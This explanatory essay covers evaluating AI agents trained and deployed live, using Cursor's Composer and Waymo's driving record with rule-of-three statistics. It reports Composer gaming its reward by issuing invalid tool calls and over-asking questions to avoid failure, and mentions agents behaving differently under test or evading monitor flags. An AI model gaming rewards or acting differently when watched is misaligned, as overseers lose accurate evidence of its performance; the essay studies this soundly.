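Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. Each update requires data from the current version of the model, because users' reactions to an older version reflect a different policy. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours.

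The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly that users had fewer bad suggestions to reject. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

Tab is unusually safe to train on live users because a bad suggestion distracts the programmer only for a moment, and the code doesn't change until the programmer accepts the suggestion. The reward is only partly grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. Pressing Tab is a real user's reaction, but the programmer usually hasn't run the code yet. If a bug in that code appears a month later, the suggestion is still recorded as a success.

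The signal also depends on how the software interprets a user's behaviour. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for Continue, an open-source coding tool. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It may therefore record a rejection when a careful programmer spends 12 seconds reading a suggestion.

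In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to catch serious declines in quality, and releases the new version, a cycle it can complete every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3% faster.

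These edits are closer to a real outcome than an accepted suggestion is, because a user who finds a fault can remove the edit. But most feedback arrives within an hour. If an agent deleted a database and payroll failed three weeks later, Cursor could have released about 100 newer versions by then, and somebody would have to trace the failure to a model that was no longer in the product.

### Rewards that favour doing nothing

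Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to get a higher reward without doing better work. Both involved avoiding tasks it might fail.

Cursor's model Composer uses commands called tool calls to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. If success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while sending an invalid call has a reward of 0.

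Discarding the failures would also have made Composer look better than it was. If it completes 70 of 100 tasks and sends broken calls on 20 of the others, discarding those 20 raises its measured success rate from 70% to 87.5% without giving users any more working results. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, especially before an irreversible action. But Composer had no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

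Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to hide, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. A benchmark would record only a higher score. This is plausible for faults that users can see, but the company found the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Users are even less likely to complain about a failure they don't notice, such as a missing backup.

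### One failure among many copies

When many users share the same model, one user's bad experience can improve the agent for everyone, but a fault in the model also affects everyone.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 database migrations per hour, each for a different company, and a new version makes one migration in every 1,000 delete a database that payroll still needs, so one company loses its data each hour. If the first company notices immediately and the developer needs five hours to release a fix, about six companies lose their data. If the new version comes out on the first day of a 30-day month and the companies don't notice until they run payroll on the last day, about 720 lose their data before the first one notices.

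The developer could first release the new version to 1% of the companies and wait for a full payroll cycle. Only about seven companies would lose their data. But the developer would wait a month for each update instead of five hours, and would give up much of the advantage of fast feedback.

The developer also sees the problem differently from the company that lost its data. Tab's training method maximises the average reward over all users, and one failure in 1,000 barely changes that average. A company with a single database faces only one run, and an average over many runs can be a poor guide to what will happen in it. Fixing the fault afterwards protects later customers but doesn't restore the lost data.

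An average can still reflect rare disasters if the developer counts them at their full cost. If a migration saves a company $500 and a lost database costs $1 million, losing one database in every 1,000 migrations costs an average of $1,000 per migration, twice what the migration saves. But if the log records the loss only as a dissatisfied reply, training may favour a version of the agent that occasionally deletes databases if it finishes slightly faster.

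### What a useful record contains

A developer can learn from a failure only if the agent's records connect it to the action that caused it. For the migration, that would require at least the following:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's observations before the action | Record counts and connected programs | Shows whether the agent could have detected the danger |
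| The exact command and the model's version | The deletion command and its target | Identifies which policy made the mistake |
| The response and the state afterwards | "Deleted", and no remaining copy | Separates a successful command from a good result |
| Any human approval or correction | The administrator's approval | Shows who made the decision and what they knew |
| The eventual outcome | The payroll failure three weeks later | Replaces the early verdict of success |

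The developer must also keep records of attempts that ended in errors, as Composer's broken tool calls showed. It must keep all records at least until the slowest important consequence has had time to appear. Keeping records conflicts with privacy, because the most useful ones may contain a customer's code or personal data.

Even a complete record of a long run may not show which step was wrong. According to Random Chaos, Cursor addresses this in Composer 2.5 by inserting a written hint at the point where the model went wrong and training the model to act as if it had received the hint. A hint such as "check which other programs use this database" could help with future migrations. But someone first has to find that point in the record and know what the agent should have done there. If the only list of connected programs was on the old server, the deletion will have erased that evidence along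 with the data.

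## What does a record without failures prove?

Suppose a developer has kept full records of 1,000 migrations, waited for every payroll to run, and found no failures. The agent may be safe, or it may fail once in 500 migrations on average. An agent with that failure rate would still complete 1,000 migrations without a failure about 14% of the time.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a session fails. If the sessions are independent and all have the same p, the chance of seeing n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

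(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, n sessions without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in that many sessions more than 95% of the time.

After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, the next 10,000 sessions would contain about 30 failures, though the true rate may be much lower. A best guess at the rate requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the chance that the next 10,000 sessions all succeed is 1,001/11,001, or about 9%. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would put that chance higher.

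A clean record is also weaker evidence if someone chose it for being clean. If 1,000 companies each run 1,000 sessions with an agent that fails in 0.3% of sessions, about 50 companies will see no failures and may recommend the agent in good faith. The history of an agent still in use has the same bias, since a fatal failure would have ended its use. The count must therefore include every agent that started, not just those still working.

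The number of sessions a developer needs depends on what a failure costs. In the earlier example, a migration saved a company $500 and a lost database cost $1 million, so the agent breaks even if it loses one database in 2,000 migrations. The developer would need about 6,000 migrations without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the agent does better than this. A single loss in the first 1,000 would cost more than those migrations had saved.

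### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars for RAND, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. The table extends the calculation to less serious outcomes, for a fleet of 100 cars that drives day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

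| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | About 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | Less than 1 month |

These are minimum figures, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. A single death would raise the first requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Safer cars would need more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

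They conclude that test-driving alone can't establish before release that a car is safe enough. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that waiting for proof could lead to more deaths overall, because cars allowed on the road early might learn to drive as well as the average human sooner. But a crash by a car that wasn't ready could cause a public backlash that stops the industry.

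### What Waymo's record shows

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of who was at fault. Those percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

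These are the company's own figures, but an independent study of its earlier driving found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, although the researchers had to judge which crashes those were. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

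For deaths, Waymo says that it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The rule of three explains why. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a perfect record would be only weak evidence. The table gives the highest death rate that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence, for different numbers of deaths in 271.3 million miles:

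| Deaths on record | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

None of these limits is below the human rate of 1.09. Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 98 miles per hour struck several vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to *waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a web page by the law firm Hastings and Hastings. The Waymo was clearly not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault for human drivers has to ignore it for Waymo too. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because Waymo's comparison covers city streets, not freeways, in places with hardly any snow.

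The fall in serious injuries makes it plausible that deaths have fallen as well, but confirming this separately will take more miles of driving. Outsiders can't do the calculation for other companies because, as IIHS notes, those companies must report crashes but not the distance they drive. Similarly, nobody can calculate a failure rate for software agents from a list of reported incidents, such as deleted databases, without knowing the total number of sessions.

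### Why agents are harder to certify

The calculation assumes that nothing relevant changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who calls this an assumption of "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A taxi on the same streets comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but a software agent often doesn't.

Developers update the model, which limits how much any one version's record can prove. If an agent carries out 1,000 migrations an hour and the developer replaces the model every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, no version completes more than 5,000 migrations. Even if none fails, that version's record alone can't show a failure rate below 0.06%. Successive versions have much in common, so older records are still some evidence, but nobody knows how much. Waymo combines the miles from all its software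 releases because dividing them would leave too few for each, and it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release.

An update can also replace one rare failure with another. In 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) suggests that Waymo may have responded by making its cars less likely to move after a crash. In November 2025, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes. The link between the two cases is a guess, but it shows how a sensible correction could cause harm in a situation its designers hadn't considered.

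The agent's tasks and permissions change too. Suppose most of the 1,000 clean sessions involved copying tables and only 20 involved deleting a live database. Based on those 20, the failure rate for deletions could still be as high as 14%. If the developer then gives the agent access to a payment system, the record contains no evidence about payments.

Sessions are often not independent either. Suppose the 1,000 migrations took place at ten companies, 100 at each, and the agent fails at a company only if some undocumented program there reads the old database. After the first migration at a company, the other 99 add almost no evidence. The developer therefore has ten independent trials, and the agent could still be dangerous at up to 26% of companies.

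### Near misses

Because disasters are rare, it helps to count events that could have become disasters. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles drove round it safely in a little over two minutes. The fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers in the truck complained of back pain. A log of crashes alone would have omitted the four earlier encounters.

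If the developer knows how often near misses turn into failures, it can estimate the failure rate before anything has failed:

failure rate = near misses per session × chance that a near miss becomes a failure.

Suppose that in the 1,000 clean sessions, the agent tried 12 times to delete live data that it shouldn't have touched, and an automatic check blocked every attempt. If the check misses 11% of dangerous commands, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's experiment, the estimated failure rate is 12/1,000 × 11%, or about 0.13% per session. The check had only about a 25% chance of blocking all 12 attempts, so the developer was lucky.

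The estimate assumes that the chance of a near miss turning into a failure stays the same, and it may not. About one in 18 injury crashes is serious in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo's own cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones instead of three. The estimate would have overstated the danger from Waymo's cars, but it could understate the danger from another system.

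A failure that looks like routine success, such as deleting the payroll data with the administrator's approval, also leaves no near miss to count. The count becomes less useful if the developer trains the agent to avoid whatever the check flags, because the agent may learn to avoid the flags without becoming safer.

### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for dangerous situations, a developer can create them in a simulator or on test servers. Suppose one company in 1,000 has an undocumented program that still reads the old database, and the agent deletes the database in half of those cases. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so a developer who tests random companies needs 2,000 tests on average to see one failure. One who puts such a program into every test will see about ten failures in 20 tests. To recover the overall rate, the developer multiplies by how common the situation really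 is:

10/20 × 1/1,000 = 0.05%.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. If tests come from a distribution Q that favours dangerous situations, while real situations come from P, each failure in a situation x has weight P(x)/Q(x).

Somebody still has to find the dangerous situations. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues automated this search for simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot. Their agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained a failure-prediction model on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. They concentrated their tests on the situations the model rated most dangerous. They reported that this found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. The search works only if the finished agent tends to fail where its weaker versions failed,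 so an agent that has developed a new kind of failure could pass.

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues proposed a different method for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test request, they estimated the probability of a harmful response, even if the model had not yet given one. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest grew predictably with the number of requests, so the researchers could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The forecast assumes that real users send the same mix of requests as the test. The method is also harder to apply to long agent tasks, where the outcome depends on the state of other systems as well as the model's response.

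Both methods are limited by their test situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the car that started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other car. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, gathered without putting anyone at risk. But every crash involved human drivers, so the test can't measure failures that only a driverless car would have, such as dragging someone after a collision. A software agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

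### Release in stages

Once a developer has learned what it can from tests, it can release the agent to a few users first. Waymo's cars first drive in a new city with a specialist on board, then carry only employees, and then the public. In Houston, Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026. It carried more than 100,000 of them before opening the service to everyone in August.

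The rule of three shows how fast such a release can grow. After n sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/n, so a next stage of k × n sessions could have about 3k failures. After 1,000 migrations without a failure, the developer should be prepared for about three failures in the next stage if it runs another 1,000, or about 30 if it runs 10,000.

Limiting the damage from each failure therefore matters as much as limiting the number of sessions. If each lost database costs $1 million, three failures cost $3 million. If the agent may only disconnect old databases, and a person deletes them after the next payroll has run, each mistake might cost $5,000 in repairs and lost time, so three would cost $15,000.

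A staged release depends on failures being discovered before the next stage begins and on later users resembling the early ones. A database agent tested on small firms with one server may fail at a bank with hundreds. The agent must also stay within its limits in practice. The Waymo that stopped on the freeway wasn't approved to drive there, but a routing error sent it there. Reaching a limit can itself be dangerous. In March 2026, according to a passenger's account that Understanding AI cites, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area, braked hard and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. Similarly, an agent that loses its permissions halfway through a migration could leave a company with some orders on the old server and some on the new one. The developer therefore has to test what happens at the limit as well as within it.
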